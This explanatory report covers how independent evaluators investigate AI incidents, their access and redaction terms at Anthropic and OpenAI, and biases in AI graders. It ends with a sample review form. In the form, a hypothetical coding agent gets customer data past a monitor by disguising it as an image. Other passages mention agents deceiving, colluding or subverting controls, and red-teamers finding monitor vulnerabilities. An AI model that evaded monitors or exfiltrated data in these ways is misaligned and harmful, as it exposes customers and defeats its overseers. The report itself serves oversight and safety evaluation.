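An outside reviewer who cannot see what a developer knew has to rely more on results. On 28 July 2026, METR published a list of questions that an independent investigation of an AI incident should answer, and the access it would need. As The Decoder summarises it, investigators should first establish what happened, including:

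- which models took part, in what conditions, and which safeguards were active
- how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident
- whether it tried to deceive people or colluded with other copies
- whether it would have done something worse in different circumstances

Reviewers should then look for causes, such as training runs that rewarded the behaviour, and ask whether the developer's planned remedies would address those causes. Asking about different circumstances is the best protection against outcome bias, because the answer does not depend on how much harm this incident happened to do.

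To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Investigators might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests starting with narrower ones that give the public basic facts.

In practice, outside researchers worked on very different terms in 2026.

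| Work | People and time | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Remote access to the model | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post |
| METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, August | Three researchers, six days on site | OpenAI could redact; METR noted redactions important to its conclusions |
| METR's assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, August to October | The equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff, over eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |
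| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people, four months | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

METR (2026) disclosed the approval requirement in the evaluation itself, so readers could take it into account. METR (2026) explains that its investigation of the Hugging Face attack mostly covered one week in July and left out OpenAI's own investigation process. The report can therefore support conclusions about how the agents behaved, but not about how well OpenAI responded.

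Anthropic offered broader terms for METR's investigation of its four incidents. Anthropic says METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it, though Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary.

A reviewer's access to evidence does not guarantee that the public will see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR held about fifteen staff interviews and took no payment,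 though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She also declined to give it to the committee, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. Readers can at least use METR's table of what it could and could not discuss to see where they have to trust METR.

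Even with a right to disclose redactions, a reviewer may not tell readers about all of them. For its earlier Frontier Risk Report, METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so companies removed some interesting supporting details without readers being told. The companies also received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy rather than for approval.

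### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 both companies announced longer-term arrangements. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

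A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

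METR's funding is more secure than its access to companies. It secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should reduce any need for fees from the companies it assesses. But it cannot investigate a company that refuses it access, and it has admitted withholding some unflattering claims, partly to protect good relations. Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who have legal authority. A legal right of access would answer Gyges's objection about revocation much better than a company's promise.

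OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of that promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

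Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made more specific criticisms in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

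Employees often know which warnings a team had and which options it rejected, so limits on interviews matter for judging decision quality. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not whether it was favourable.

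Evaluators inside a company can also test safeguards without waiting for an accident. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether the company's alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception.

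Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims, which would give them a standard fixed in advance. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers four areas at OpenAI, including whether models have tried to subvert their controls during internal use and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. If monitors are unlikely to detect that reasoning, a record of no known attempts is weaker evidence that none occurred.

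### Do AI graders help?

Companies increasingly use AI models to grade transcripts and incidents. An investigator can delete the ending before a model grades a case, although a famous incident may be in the model's training data. A model also has no access to its last answer unless the investigator supplies it, so testers can measure its outcome bias directly by giving it hundreds of cases twice, with a different ending each time. This is much harder to do with people.

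*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) includes a test of whether AI judges look only at final results. The judge compares two answers to a maths or science question. Both reach the correct result, but the researchers have broken the reasoning in the one that was originally better. A judge that still prefers that answer may be ignoring the reasoning.

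This was one of twelve bias tests run on seven language models and eight typed decision models. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of text. Every typed model showed bias in at least three of the twelve tests, and the 2026 language models showed less. The typed models were especially sensitive to tone. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, so an incident grader might also react to how upset a report sounds.

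AI graders can also copy earlier verdicts. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models decide 65 borderline requests, such as refund claims, under written policies. Each request came with three similar past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by 39.1 percentage points.

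Instructions only partly reduced the effect of recorded past decisions on DeepSeek's judgments. When Yao and colleagues warned the model that past decisions might be wrong and told it to decide by the written criteria, the effect fell from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling it not to rely on past decisions at all reduced the effect only to 29.1 points. Three smaller Claude and GPT models also followed the recorded decisions, but the researchers detected no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

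The past cases still influenced the models after the recorded decisions were removed. All six Claude and GPT models had approval rates 13 to 41 points lower when the facts of the past cases clearly called for approval than when they called for denial, apparently because a borderline request looked weak next to strong ones.

These were consumer claims, and the recorded decisions were earlier verdicts rather than real-world harm. But the same effects could distort incident reviews. If earlier reviewers rated a safeguard "adequate" whenever nothing bad followed, a grader that consults an archive of their verdicts may repeat their outcome bias. If the archive contains only disasters, a serious near miss may look mild by comparison. Before using such a grader, a company can reverse the old verdicts and swap in different old cases to see whether its ratings change.

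### A review form for one safeguard

The procedures can fit on a single form. Suppose a company uses a live monitor to stop its coding agents from sending customer data outside, and an agent gets some data past the monitor by disguising it as an image. The company wrote the form's first entry before launch. Reviewers complete the next four from records that end when the monitor missed the data, then rate the monitor before anyone tells them the outcome.

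| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prior estimate | The monitor will miss 10% of attempts. Retrain it if it misses more than 20% overall, or more than half of the attempts that use any one method. |
| Exposure | 40 attempts in six months, according to a separate search of the logs. The monitor missed 4 (10%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 23%). |
| Barriers left | A network filter that misses 20% of such attempts, then a human reviewer who misses half of what gets past the filter. Chance of a leak: 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. |
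| Counterfactual severity | Major: a stranger obtains the bank details of 50,000 customers. |
| Replay rate | In 200 replays from just before the attempt, the agent sent disguised data 120 times. The monitor missed 84 of these (70%, with an interval of about 61% to 77%). |
| Outcome, revealed last | The network filter blocked the data, and nothing leaked. |

The monitor's overall record matches the forecast, although 40 attempts are too few to rule out a miss rate above 20%. The replays show that the monitor usually fails against this disguise. Its 70% miss rate is well above the limit the company set before launch, so the company should retrain it. The choice to adopt the monitor may still have been reasonable. To judge that, reviewers would check whether the launch record includes tests of the disguises that were well known at the time.

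Someone who saw only the last row might have concluded that the safeguards worked and left the monitor unchanged. If the filter and the human reviewer had both failed and the data had leaked, the first five entries would be the same, so the monitor should get the same rating.

Reviewers may change their rating after reading the outcome only if they name something new they learned from it. For example, they might learn that the filter blocked the data only because an engineer was testing a stricter setting that day. They would then reconsider the 20% miss rate for the filter's usual setting and keep the original entry beside the correction.
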